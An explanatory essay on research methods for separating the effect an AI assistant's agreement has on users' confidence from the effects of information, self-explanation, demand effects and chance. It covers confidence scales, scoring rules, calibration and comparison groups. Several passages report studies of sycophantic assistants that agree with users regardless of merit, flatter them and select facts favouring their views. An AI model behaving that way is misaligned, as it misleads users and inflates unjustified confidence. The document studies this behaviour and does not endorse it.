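# Measuring whether using an AI assistant changes people's confidence, apart from its agreeing with them

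## Why a rise in confidence after using an assistant is hard to explain

To study how AI assistants such as ChatGPT affect people's judgement, researchers often ask people to answer a question and rate how sure they are, then ask for both again after they talk to an assistant. The second rating is often higher than the first. Several different things can raise it, and researchers can't tell from the two ratings alone which were responsible.

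Ana, an invented user, hears a grinding noise from her car. She thinks the brake pads have worn out and rates her confidence at 60 out of 100. After exchanging a few messages about the problem with an assistant, she still thinks it's the brake pads, and her confidence is now 75.

Ana's confidence may have risen because the assistant told her something she did not know, for instance that a noise heard only during braking points to the pads rather than to a wheel bearing. Or it may simply have agreed with her ("brake pads sounds right") without giving a reason. It is also possible that the assistant contributed nothing. Ana had to think about when she hears the noise in order to describe it, and while typing she may have remembered that it stops when she lifts her foot off the pedal. Writing an unsent email to a friend would have helped her just as much. She may also have given a higher number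 because she guessed that the researcher expected one, since a study that asks for the same rating before and after a chat makes its purpose fairly plain. Psychologists call this kind of change a demand effect. Finally, her rating may have changed by chance. Few people carry an exact number in their heads, and someone who says 60 now might say 70 five minutes later even if nothing happens in between.

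These causes can also partly offset each other. If the assistant's agreement raised confidence by 20 points and its mention of a possible wheel bearing problem lowered it by 5 (both figures are invented), the recorded rise would be the same 15 points.

### What exactly went up

Confidence here means how sure a person is of an answer. After a conversation, a study can measure it for two answers. Confidence in the final answer is how sure people are of the answer they now hold, even if they have changed it. Confidence in the starting answer is how sure they now are of the answer they gave before the conversation. The two are the same for Ana because she kept her answer. If she had switched to the wheel bearing, she might have been 75 sure of that and only 15 sure of the brake pads. A study that recorded only the 75 would have shown a rise in confidence, even though she had become less sure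 of her starting answer.

Attitude extremity, which is how far a position lies from the middle of a scale, is a third quantity. A person who thinks a four-day working week suits some trades and not others can be certain of that moderate view. Somebody else may tick "strongly agree" but be unsure of their answer.

Using an assistant can bring people's choices closer together while making them more confident. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a pool of thirty, which ranged from investing a portfolio to sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly given no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with an assistant instructed to please them more. The ordinary assistant brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together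 by 0.22 standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out a set of answers is). Yet participants' confidence that they had made the best decision rose by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in tasks that depended on preference. The gap between two groups' choices is not quite the same as how extreme one person's choice is, but anyone who had inferred the change in confidence from the change in choices would have got its direction wrong.

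Persuasion and conformity describe how a person's position came to change. Persuasion here means a change in what a person privately believes, produced by the reasons or information they were given. Communication scholars often define it more broadly. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that requires a successful, intentional effort to influence someone who remains free to refuse. The definition here leaves out intention, to avoid having to settle whether an assistant intends anything. Conformity is a shift towards a position because someone else holds it, whether or not the person privately accepts it.

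Persuasion and conformity can each happen alone. If the assistant describes the symptoms of both faults without taking a side, and Ana changes her mind, it has persuaded her, since there was no position for her to conform to. If it says "wheel bearing" without giving a reason, and she writes that down, she has conformed without being persuaded. In the classic conformity experiments, the other people gave a different answer from the participant's own, so conformity showed up as a changed answer. An assistant usually agrees with the user, and in that case conformity can show up only as more confidence in the same answer.

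The two remaining terms, agreement bias and sycophancy, describe the assistant. Agreement bias is an assistant's tendency to side with the user more often than the merits warrant. A single "you're right" isn't enough to show this bias, because Ana may well be right. Detecting it takes many conversations and some standard for how often agreement was deserved. Sycophancy is the wider habit of pleasing the user, which includes agreement bias, flattery and avoiding challenge. Researchers have measured it in ways that hardly overlap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of them: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a personal conflict, supporting their politics, and failing to question how they framed a request. So two papers that both report an "effect of sycophancy" may have varied different behaviors.

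Agreement bias is by definition part of sycophancy, but the other parts can occur without it. For example, an assistant might call Ana's description wonderfully clear and then tell her she is wrong, which flatters her without agreeing with her. An assistant that answers "correct" to every guess but never compliments her has agreement bias without flattery. Both assistants are sycophantic even if Ana ignores them and her confidence doesn't change.

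### Why people move towards a position

The standard account of why other people's positions move us comes from Deutsch and Gerard (1955), *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They complained that earlier investigators had used "group influence" loosely for many different social factors, and they separated two. Informational influence is an influence to "accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to conform with another's positive expectations, which feel good to fulfil and alienating to disappoint, so a person may go along with someone's position to gain approval or avoid disapproval.

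Deutsch and Gerard thought that wanting to agree with others and treating their beliefs as evidence usually occur together, but they gave an example of each occurring alone. People can say things they disbelieve because others believe them, and they can accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

An assistant's bare "yes" is evidence that a user is right only if the assistant agrees more often with users who are right than with users who are wrong. At a confidence of 60 out of 100, Ana's odds of being right are 1.5 to 1. Suppose the assistant agrees with 90 per cent of users who are right and 45 per cent of users who are wrong. Its agreement is then twice as likely if she is right, so her odds double to 3 to 1 and her confidence should rise to 75. If it instead agrees with 95 per cent of users who are right and 90 per cent of those who are wrong, her odds rise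 only to about 1.58 to 1, and her confidence should be 61. (All these rates are invented.) Ana can't tell the two cases apart from the conversation, because she never sees how the assistant would have replied had she been wrong.

Normative influence from an AI assistant can't safely be ruled out in advance, even though a program's approval is worth nothing. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that normative or informational influence works the same way with AI agents as with people. The agents often lack the empathy, credibility and authority that make human groups influential, and several may run on the same data, so that five of them agreeing is no better evidence than one. Yet participants who discussed social issues with one, three or five agents reported more pressure to go along when there were several. A single assistant may exert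 much less. The pressure can also come from people's expectations of themselves, which Deutsch and Gerard counted as a source of normative influence. Someone who has just written down an answer, for example, may feel bound to stand by it. A demand effect is similar, except that participants feel pressure to do what they think the researcher expects.

Herbert Kelman, another social psychologist, was more interested in how deep a change goes and how long it lasts. He started from the contrast between public conformity and private acceptance, but grew dissatisfied with it over cases such as ideological conversion and "thought reform", as he later recalled in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). The converts sincerely believed what they now said, but the belief was separate from their other values and needed constant support from outside. He therefore used three processes instead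 of two in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958).

*Processes of Opinion Change* (Kelman, 1961) describes three ways people accept influence. In compliance, they accept it to get a favourable reaction, and the change shows only while the person influencing them can observe them. In identification, they accept it to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. They believe the new opinion, but express it only when that relationship is on their minds. In internalisation, they accept it because the content fits their values or helps solve a problem, and the opinion then no longer depends on its source. Internalisation need not be rational. Kelman gives the example of an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they fit a paranoid view of the world. He adds that the three processes seldom occur in pure form.

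Ana's 75 could reflect any of these. If it falls back to 60 on an anonymous form that she knows the assistant will never receive, she was complying. If it stays at 75 only while she is thinking of herself as someone who works things out with her assistant, that looks like identification. If she would say 75 to a mechanic a month later, having forgotten where she got the idea, she has internalised it. Kelman tested his scheme in much the same way, by varying the conditions under which people answered.

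Authors disagree on what "conformity" covers. Kelman's "public conformity" refers only to outward behaviour. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* also includes real changes of opinion. So does *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), a study of advice from panels of AI models, which uses the word for both informational and normative forms. In research on whether language models themselves conform, *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) notes that many studies have treated conformity simply as a change of opinion, a definition that would also include people persuaded by a good argument.

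From here on the question is which of three things moved the person:

- reasons, which is persuasion;
- a position taken as evidence, which is informational influence;
- a position felt as pressure, which is normative influence.

Conformity here means being influenced by another's position, either as evidence or as pressure to agree, but not by the reasons given for it. This is slightly narrower than Deutsch and Gerard's account, in which "information obtained from another" could include arguments as well as a verdict. The difference matters because assistants nearly always give a verdict and arguments in the same message.

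### Why use and agreement come together

The obvious study would compare the confidence of people who used an assistant with that of people who did not. This would measure the effect of the whole conversation, but it could not separate the effect of the information from the effect of agreement, because ordinary assistants tend to agree with the user even when no one tells them to.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured one model's tendency to agree with users. On a benchmark of opinion questions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time with no special instructions, and 54.8 per cent of the time when told to judge claims on their merits. The difference is a rough measure of how much agreement was not based on the merits, for one small model and one set of questions. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar tendency in real conversations.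 Their ordinary assistant offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. In all thirty tasks, it was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical. When they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, the average model was about as sycophantic as theirs.

That figure of 63 per cent concerns arguments, which makes the confounding worse than it first looks. Agreement bias affects which reasons the user hears, as well as whether the assistant says "you're right". Ana's assistant might give her three true facts that point to the brake pads and leave out a fourth that points to the bearing. If those facts made her more confident, that would be persuasion, but agreement bias would have affected which facts she heard. Removing the compliments and the verdict from the assistant's replies would leave that part of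 the bias in place.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the higher confidence in their study to useful information. This has some support, since the chat also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. But agreement could have raised confidence in the same conversations, and accuracy can't be measured in the tasks that depended on preference. One hypothesis in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) is that an unmodified chatbot raises confidence because of its sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's study has the opposite gap, because all its participants talked to an assistant and it can't show what would have happened to confidence without one.

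Outside the laboratory, people also choose their assistants. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to return to a sycophantic model for similar questions. If they act on that, regular users will disproportionately be people whose assistant sides with them. This preference seems to have a limit, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the merits-first version less satisfying than the ordinary one, but rated the sycophantic versions no more satisfying. People may dislike being challenged more than they want praise, which would keep them with assistants that already tend to agree with them.

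Researchers also can't easily make an assistant agree more without changing its other behavior. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy. The high-sycophancy chatbots scored 2.17 standard deviations higher on uncritical agreement, but also 1.85 higher on obsequiousness and 0.46 higher on excitement. If people who used the two kinds of chatbot differed in confidence, any of these three differences could be the cause.

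To explain Ana's 15-point rise in confidence, researchers must therefore answer several questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What went up: confidence in the starting answer, confidence in the final answer, or the extremity of the position?
2. Would it have gone up anyway, through the person's own thinking, the wish to give the expected answer, or chance? This calls for a no-assistant group, participants who answer the same questions without talking to an assistant, and for some separate check on what participants thought the researcher wanted.
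3. How much of the remaining rise depends on the assistant's siding with the user, and how much would an equally informative assistant without agreement bias have produced?
4. Did people move because of reasons, because they took the assistant's position as evidence, or because they felt it as pressure?
5. Was the rise justified? That is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If people like Ana are right three times in four, 75 is the proper figure for them, even if all that got them there was an assistant that says yes to everyone.

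## Choosing how to measure confidence

Researchers who ask people how confident they are after a conversation must decide whether to ask about their starting answer or their final one. If some people change their answers, this choice can reverse a study's result.

Suppose ten people wrongly say New York is further north than Rome, and each is 70 per cent sure. After talking to an assistant, six still say New York and are each 75 per cent sure. The other four now say Rome and are each 85 per cent sure, which means they are 15 per cent sure of New York.

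| | Confidence before | Final answer, after | Starting answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six who kept New York | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Four who switched to Rome | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Average of all ten | 70 | 79 | 51 |

On average, these people became 9 points more confident in their final answer and 19 points less confident in their starting answer. A researcher who recorded only one of the two could accurately report that the assistant made people more confident or less confident, depending on which one they recorded.

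Confidence in the starting answer is the better measure of what an assistant's agreement does, because agreement supports the view the user started with. A measure of confidence in the final answer also covers people whom the assistant persuaded to drop that view. But it better predicts what people will do next, since someone who is 85 per cent sure of a new answer is unlikely to check it, whatever they thought before. In most studies, researchers can ask about both, provided they say in advance which one they will use to answer their main question.

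When a question has only two possible answers, researchers can work out one confidence rating from the other. With three or more, they have to ask for both. If Ana switches to the wheel bearing and is 75 per cent sure of it, she could be anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent sure of the brake pads, because the noise might have a third cause. The form should also remind her of her starting answer, which she may have forgotten or remember as closer to her new one.

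It is tempting to avoid the problem by analysing only the people who kept their answer, but this can create a difference out of nothing. Say half of a group start at 50 and half at 90, and the assistant persuades all the 50s to switch. The people who kept their answer now average 90. In a no-assistant group where nobody switches, the average is still 70. The assistant seems to have added 20 points, although nobody became more confident in the answer they started with. (These figures are invented too.)

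Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants only about their final choice, so the rise in confidence they found doesn't show that people grew surer of what they first thought.

### Scales, ranges and bets

The simplest measure for a factual question is a rating from 0 to 100 of how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers can compare this rating directly with how often people are right. On a two-option question, confidence in the final answer should not fall below 50, since anyone below 50 ought to switch. Confidence in the starting answer can fall below 50, so it needs the whole scale. A slider from 50 to 100 would hide the fall to 15 in the example above. The ratings are also less precise than they look, because people round them, and some say 50 when they mean they have no idea.

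Verbal scales use phrases such as "fairly sure" and "very sure", or numbers with words at the two ends. They are easy to answer and suit opinions as well as facts. But "very sure" may mean 80 per cent to one person and 99 to another. If researchers assign people to groups at random, such differences tend to average out, so the groups can still be compared. A verbal scale can't show whether confidence was justified, because no particular share of correct answers corresponds to "fairly sure".

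Many decisions have answers on a scale, such as how much of $100 to invest. Few people would claim that $40 is exactly right, so it makes more sense to ask whether it is close. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked participants how much a lottery was worth to them, and then how certain they were, in per cent, that its true value to them lay within a $1 window around that figure. For estimates of a probability, they used a window of 2 percentage points. VoxEU's *Cognitive uncertainty* describes a variant in which participants choose the window themselves. Someone who values a 70 per cent chance of winning $20 at $13 might be certain only that the right figure lies between $11 and $15. The width of a fixed window affects the rating, so researchers have to use the same width for every group.

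Two papers on "confidence" may therefore have measured different things. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) lists several measures from recent economics: how certain people are, on a numerical scale, that their choice was correct; the percentage chance they give to having picked the best option; and how certain they are that a value lies within an interval.

Researchers can also infer confidence from the bets people are willing to make. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), participants stated a belief and then compared two ways of winning $3, a bet that paid out if their belief was within three percentage points of the truth and a lottery with known odds. If someone prefers to bet on her belief until the lottery offers a 70 per cent chance of winning, her confidence is 70 per cent.

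To give the participant a reason to answer honestly, a computer can draw the lottery's odds at random after she names her switching point. If the odds are at least as good as that point, she plays the lottery. Otherwise she bets on her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure, naming 80 could make her miss a 75 per cent lottery, and naming 60 could leave her with a 65 per cent one. Her attitude to risk does not matter, because both bets pay $3 or nothing. The method assumes that she treats a 70 per cent chance of being right like a 70 per cent chance in a lottery, so people who enjoy betting on their own judgement will look more confident than they are.

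### Paying for honest ratings

A scoring rule sets how much people are paid, based on the probability they report and whether they are right. Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a researcher pays £10 times the reported probability if the answer is right, and £10 times one minus that probability if it is wrong. Someone who is 70 per cent sure and says so will earn £7 or £3, which averages £5.80. If she claims to be 100 per cent sure, she will earn £10 or nothing, which averages £7.

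The quadratic rule fixes this by squaring the error. If *r* is the reported probability, written as a fraction, the payment is

- £10 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the answer is right;
- £10 × [1 − *r*²] if the answer is wrong.

The same person, still 70 per cent sure, now faces these payments:

| Reported confidence | Paid if right | Paid if wrong | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £7.50 | £7.50 | £7.50 |
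| 70 | £9.10 | £5.10 | £7.90 |
| 90 | £9.90 | £1.90 | £7.50 |
| 100 | £10.00 | £0.00 | £7.00 |

She earns the most on average by reporting her true confidence, whatever it is. If she thinks the probability is *p* and reports *r*, her average payment is £10 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]. She controls only the last term, the square of the gap between what she reports and what she thinks, which is zero when she reports honestly.

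However, the incentive to report honestly is weak when the exaggeration is small. Exaggerating by 10 points costs a participant 10p on average, and exaggerating by 5 points costs 2.5p, so someone who wants to give the researcher the expected answer can do it almost free. People who dislike risk also have a reason to shift their rating towards 50, because a rating of 50 pays £7.50 for certain. Researchers can remove that reason by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in cash. If they score ratings from before and after the conversation, they should pay for only one, chosen at random, so that participants can't use one rating to insure against the other.

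Scoring rules and bets both need a fact that settles who was right, so they don't work for opinions. A rating of how likely an opinion is to be "correct" has no clear meaning. Verbal scales and range ratings still work. Enke and Graeber used their range rating for valuations of lotteries, where the best answer depends on a person's own taste for risk. They found that less certain people gave more variable answers when they faced the same decision again.

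That link suggests that confidence in an opinion might be about whether the person would give the same opinion again. Koriat and Adiv (2011) propose that people form an attitude from whichever considerations come to mind, and that their certainty reflects how likely they would be to reach the same attitude from a fresh set. Researchers can then check confidence against whether people repeat their opinion when asked again. Paying people for repeating it would not make sense, since anyone can repeat an answer to win the money.

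### Right and wrong answers

With factual questions, researchers can check calibration (for example, whether people are right 70 per cent of the time when they say they are 70 per cent confident). They can also measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones.

The three people in the next table are invented. Each answers 100 four-option questions and gets 70 right. The first is 70 per cent sure of every answer. The second, based on an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), says 100 per cent whenever she is right and 99 per cent whenever she is wrong. The third says 90 per cent on sixty questions and gets 54 of them right, then says 40 per cent on the other forty and gets 16 right.

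| | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Overall average | Calibration | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 70 | 70 | 70 | Perfect | None |
| Second person | 100 | 99 | 99.7 | Poor | Perfect |
| Third person | 79 | 50 | 70 | Perfect | Moderate |

An assistant that said "you're right" to all 100 answers might add 10 points to each of the third person's ratings. He would become overconfident, but his confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as before. If the assistant agreed only when he was right, the gap between his confidence in right answers and in wrong ones would widen. Comparing this gap with and without the assistant can therefore help show whether people gained confidence in the answers they got right.

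Sensitivity is hard to compare between groups, though, because it depends on how good people are at the questions. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, explains this dependence by assuming that someone facing a two-option question gets a noisy impression favouring one option, chooses that option, and feels surer when the impression is stronger. d′ ("d-prime") measures the quality of these impressions in standard deviations.

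Suppose two people each say they are "sure" when an impression lies more than one standard deviation from neutral. The first has a d′ of 1 and gets 69 per cent of questions right. Under the model, she will be sure of 45 per cent of her right answers and 22 per cent of her wrong ones. The second has a d′ of 2, gets 84 per cent right, and will be sure of 59 per cent of his right answers and 14 per cent of his wrong ones. His confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better because he has better information about the questions, even though he judges his answers by the same rule as she does. An assistant that makes people more accurate can likewise widen the gap between their confidence in right and wrong answers without making them any better at judging their own answers.

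Meta-d′ adjusts for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings across right and wrong answers. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means that the person used all the information behind their answers when rating their confidence, and a lower value means that they used only part of it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version that subtracts d′ instead of dividing by it, and newer measures from information theory that depend less on the assumptions behind meta-d′.

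Servajean and Servajean note that the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ can exceed 1 if people get new information after answering but before rating their confidence. This happens when people rate their confidence in their starting answer after talking to the assistant. A ratio above 1 could then simply mean that the assistant told them something useful. Researchers who want to know how well people judge their own answers should calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the final answers.

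Another limit is that the method was designed for two-option questions. Recent work has also challenged the claim that the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy and of a general tendency to be confident. The method also needs a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean ran at least 10,000 trials per task on language models, whereas a person in a chat study may answer ten questions. A more practical approach is to pick questions that pilot participants answer about equally well with and without the assistant, and then compare confidence on right and wrong answers directly.

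### Two kinds of certainty about an opinion

Someone who says she is certain of her view on a four-day working week may mean that she knows what she thinks, or that she thinks her view is right. In *Unpacking Attitude Certainty*, Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) call the first kind of certainty "attitude clarity" and the second "attitude correctness". In the first of their four experiments, answers to questions about clarity and correctness formed separate clusters. Repeatedly expressing an attitude affected clarity in the second experiment, and feedback on how far others agreed with participants affected correctness in the third. In the fourth, clarity and correctness each made people more resistant to messages arguing against their attitude.

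A conversation with an assistant involves both expressing a view and hearing agreement. Ana might state her opinion on a four-day week, restate it when the assistant asks what she means, and then defend it. That alone could make the opinion clearer to her. Feeling that the assistant is paying attention could do the same, since *Values and attitude certainty* summarises research in which being listened to raised speakers' clarity but not their sense of correctness. If the assistant's agreement has an effect of its own, it should appear mainly in her sense of correctness. This prediction is less secure than the original findings, because participants in the third experiment learned about a consensus among other people, and one assistant's agreement may count for less.

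Measuring clarity and correctness separately takes only a few extra questions. Clarity questions ask how certain people are that they know their true attitude, and correctness questions ask how certain they are that it is the correct attitude to have. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, participants answered four clarity questions and three correctness questions on nine-point scales, and all seven answers were combined into a single score. A researcher who did the same in a chat study could not tell the effect of talking from the effect of agreement.

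### When to ask

To measure confidence in the starting answer, researchers have to ask for that answer before the conversation. They can also ask for a confidence rating then, as a baseline for measuring how far each person moved. Asking again straight afterwards measures the immediate effect, and asking days or weeks later shows whether it lasted. But some people will not come back for the later questions, and others will have looked up the answer or discussed it with someone else.

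Asking beforehand may change what people say afterwards. Someone who has written "New York, 70" may feel committed to it, or may think harder about the question than she otherwise would. With opinions, the first question also makes people express their view once more, and repeated expression affects clarity. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* proves that adding its confidence question did not weaken participants' financial incentive to state their beliefs honestly, but the extra question could still have changed how they thought.

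Researchers can test whether answering beforehand changes the assistant's apparent effect by asking for a first answer from only half the people who use the assistant and half of those who don't. In an invented example, among people who answered beforehand, final confidence averages 80 with the assistant and 72 without it. Among people who did not, it averages 84 and 70. The assistant's apparent effect is then 8 points with the first question and 14 without it, which would suggest that committing to an answer made people less responsive to the assistant. This check works only for confidence in the final answer, because researchers don't know the starting answers of people who never gave one.

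### Confidence in oneself and in the assistant

People can become more confident in an answer without becoming more confident in their own ability. Ana may be 75 per cent sure of her answer about the brake pads because she thinks she has understood the problem, or because she thinks the assistant understands cars. Researchers can help distinguish these reasons by asking her to rate her own ability and the assistant's reliability separately from her confidence in the answer. If they want to know whether trust made people easier to influence, they should ask for the rating of the assistant before the conversation, since a rating given afterwards may be a result of it.

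In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a work retreat, sometimes with advice written by GPT-4. Before and after planning each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in planning it and in the AI's information. The researchers had generated the advice beforehand, so it could not respond to anything a participant had said. This makes the study useful for looking at advice without agreement bias, but the setup is much less like a conversation.

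In the first experiment, 200 participants could choose whether to see the advice, and they requested it for 81 per cent of events. People who were less confident in themselves, or more confident in the AI, were more likely to ask. Those who declined gained more self-confidence afterwards, but this may be because of the kind of person who declines. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 300 people either to receive advice on the second and third events or to receive none at all.

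Advice raised confidence in the AI by 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers also conclude that it raised people's self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weak. Average self-confidence after planning was practically identical in the two groups (p = .999). The researchers base their conclusion on the finding that self-confidence before planning predicted self-confidence afterwards less strongly among people who received advice (a slope of 0.68, against 0.79 without advice). Since the averages were practically equal, this suggests that advice raised self-confidence in people who started low and reduced it in people who started high. This finding is itself uncertain, because the p-value was .042 and the researchers had extended the sample from 200 after an inconclusive first analysis, as their plan allowed.

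Any effect the advice had on confidence did not carry over to the fourth event, which both groups planned without advice. People who had received advice earlier were no more confident in themselves, or in the AI, than people who had not.

The wording of the questions also limits what the study can show. "How confident were you in planning this event?" is about doing the task, and a person could feel confident about that while doubting parts of the plan. Participants had no starting answer to keep or abandon. After planning, those who had not seen any advice had to rate the AI by imagining they had used it, so part of the 0.24 may be the difference between experience and guesswork.

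It is also unclear what counts as an accurate plan. People with advice included 56 per cent of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44 per cent for people without it. But the researchers had removed three important steps from the advice, and people who received it included only 18 per cent of those, compared with 25 per cent in the other group. If participants had also rated how likely their plan was to contain every essential step, the researchers could have checked those ratings against the removed steps.

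## Choosing the comparison groups

To measure how much an assistant raised people's confidence, researchers have to estimate how confident the same people would have become without it. They usually choose at random which participants get the assistant, then subtract the other group's average change in confidence from that of the assistant's users. This removes the effect of anything both groups did, but the result still includes the effect of everything that only the assistant's users did, which may be much more than reading its replies.

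In an invented example, confidence in the final answer rises by an average of 15 points among people who use an assistant and 2 points among people who simply answer again. The 13-point difference is a fair estimate of the whole conversation's effect. But the people who used the assistant also spent a few minutes thinking about the question and putting their thoughts into words. They could have done both on their own, and some evidence suggests that this would have made them more confident.

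### Why explaining an answer may be enough

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, reported three studies in which people discussed a decision with others before making the final choice alone. Some decisions were predictions of sports results, and others were dilemmas in which someone has to choose between a safe option and a riskier but more rewarding one.

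In the two studies that used sports predictions, discussion made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy, calibration or resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones). This is evidence against a common view at the time, that people use such discussions to collect information. If they did, their predictions should have become more accurate, or they should at least have become better at telling which of their predictions were likely to be right.

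The dilemmas had no correct answers, so Heath and Gonzalez looked at how people responded to disagreement. People who are collecting information should change their choice when they hear arguments against it, or at least become less sure. Few participants did either, and even those whose discussion partners all disagreed with them often did not.

Heath and Gonzalez call their explanation "rationale construction". When people have to explain a choice to others, they build a case for it, and having a case makes them more confident. In the third study, people built a case for their position without talking to anyone, and their confidence also rose.

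Ana may likewise have become more confident before she sent her message, because she built a case for the brake pads as she typed. If the comparison group writes nothing, researchers will attribute that added confidence to the assistant. To avoid this error, they need a group that reasons through the same kind of question without the assistant.

The size of the increase in a chat study is unknown. Heath and Gonzalez describe their third study as a preliminary test. It showed that people can become more confident by building a case on their own, but not that this explains the whole rise after a discussion. People may also work harder to justify themselves to someone who might object than to a chatbot that usually agrees.

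### What each group removes

Researchers can use several comparison groups, including a writing group. Each group's task has something different in common with a conversation, so subtracting that group's change in confidence from the AI group's change answers a different question.

| Comparison group | What subtracting it removes | What remains in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Effects of answering twice, chance changes in ratings | Everything that happened during the conversation |
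| Thinking alone for the same time | Effects of answering twice, time to think | Writing, information, agreement, contact with an assistant |
| Writing down one's reasons | Effects of answering twice, time to think, building a case | Information, agreement, contact with an assistant |
| Chatting about an unrelated topic | Effects of answering twice, the delay, contact with an assistant | Thinking and writing about the question, information about it, agreement with the answer |
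| Reading a fixed text | Effects of answering twice, the information in the text | Writing, agreement, replies that respond to the user |
| Talking to a person | Whatever the two conversations have in common | Differences between the assistant and that person |

A comparison group with no assistant is the right choice for testing whether giving people an assistant makes them more confident overall, for whatever reason. Researchers should decide what this group may do instead. If its members can search the web, the study measures the effect of an assistant compared with a search engine, and some of them may open an assistant in another tab.

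**Thinking alone.** Researchers could ask people to keep thinking about the question until a timer runs out. To match the time closely, they could set each person's timer to the length of a conversation picked at random from the assistant group. The match will still be imperfect, because people in a conversation spend part of the time reading and waiting, and people thinking alone may get distracted.

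**Writing down one's reasons.** Instructions such as "Give the best reasons for your answer" ask people to argue for one side, which may raise their confidence more than a typical message to an assistant would. Ana, for example, might only have described the noise and asked what it was. A closer match is to ask people to type the message they would send to an assistant, then tell them that no reply is coming. They still won't get the assistant's follow-up questions, which often prompt users to give more reasons. To subtract the effect of those questions too, researchers can show the writing group a few fixed ones, such as "What makes you think so?"

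One comparison group chats with the assistant about an unrelated topic, such as holidays. A pleasant conversation may make people feel better about everything, including their answers about the car, and comparing against this group removes that general effect. It also means both groups have a reason to suspect that the study is about AI. The drawback is that the holiday chat stops people thinking about the car. If they forget some of their reasons and become less sure, the assistant will appear to have raised confidence by more than it did.

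**Reading a fixed text.** A fixed text gives people information but can't respond to their opinions by agreeing with them. Colombatto and colleagues' pre-written advice on planning events worked this way. However, researchers have to choose which facts to include. If the text gives both sides equal space, the difference between the groups will include the effect of the assistant choosing facts that support the user's view. If the text leans towards each reader's starting answer as much as the assistant does, the comparison will remove that effect. Researchers measuring agreement bias should normally use the balanced text, because choosing facts that support the user's view is part of that bias.

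**Talking to a person.** This comparison is useful for finding out whether an AI assistant affects confidence differently from a person, but much less useful for finding out why confidence rose. If people's confidence rises 15 points whether they talk to an assistant or a stranger, both may have raised it by agreeing with them. The person should use the same typed interface as the assistant, and researchers have to decide whether to tell participants who is replying. They also need to record how much the person knew and how often the person agreed with participants, or they will not know what caused any difference.

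Running several of these groups and subtracting all their effects only works if the effects are additive, and they may overlap. The figures below are again invented.

| Group | Average rise in confidence in the final answer |
|---|---|
| Answers again straight away | 2 |
| Writes down reasons | 9 |
| Reads a balanced text | 7 |
| Writes down reasons, then reads the text | 10 |
| Uses the assistant | 15 |

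People who used the assistant gained 15 points, compared with 10 for people who both wrote and read the text, so the assistant contributed 5 points beyond writing and information. Adding the separate effects would leave only 1 point for the assistant, because people gain 2 points by simply answering again, writing adds 7 and reading adds 5, for a total of 14. Perhaps that total is too high because many of the people who did both had already thought of the facts in the text while writing.

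A group that writes and then reads is the most useful single comparison for a study of agreement. A no-assistant group is the next to add, because it shows the total effect. Even the 5 points don't measure agreement alone, because the assistant also answered people's questions. Isolating agreement requires a second assistant that differs only in how often it agrees. Every extra group leaves fewer participants in the others, which makes small differences harder to detect.

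### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann used the simplest of these comparisons. Each of their 1,510 participants, all U.S. adults, made ten decisions: three without a chat, three after talking to an ordinary chatbot, three after talking to a more sycophantic one, and one in a condition chosen at random from these three.

Because the same people made decisions in all three conditions, someone who is always confident could not make one condition look better than another. But a conversation about one decision may affect the next. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this in people's choices and found similar effects in the first five decisions and the last five, but they did not run the same check for certainty.

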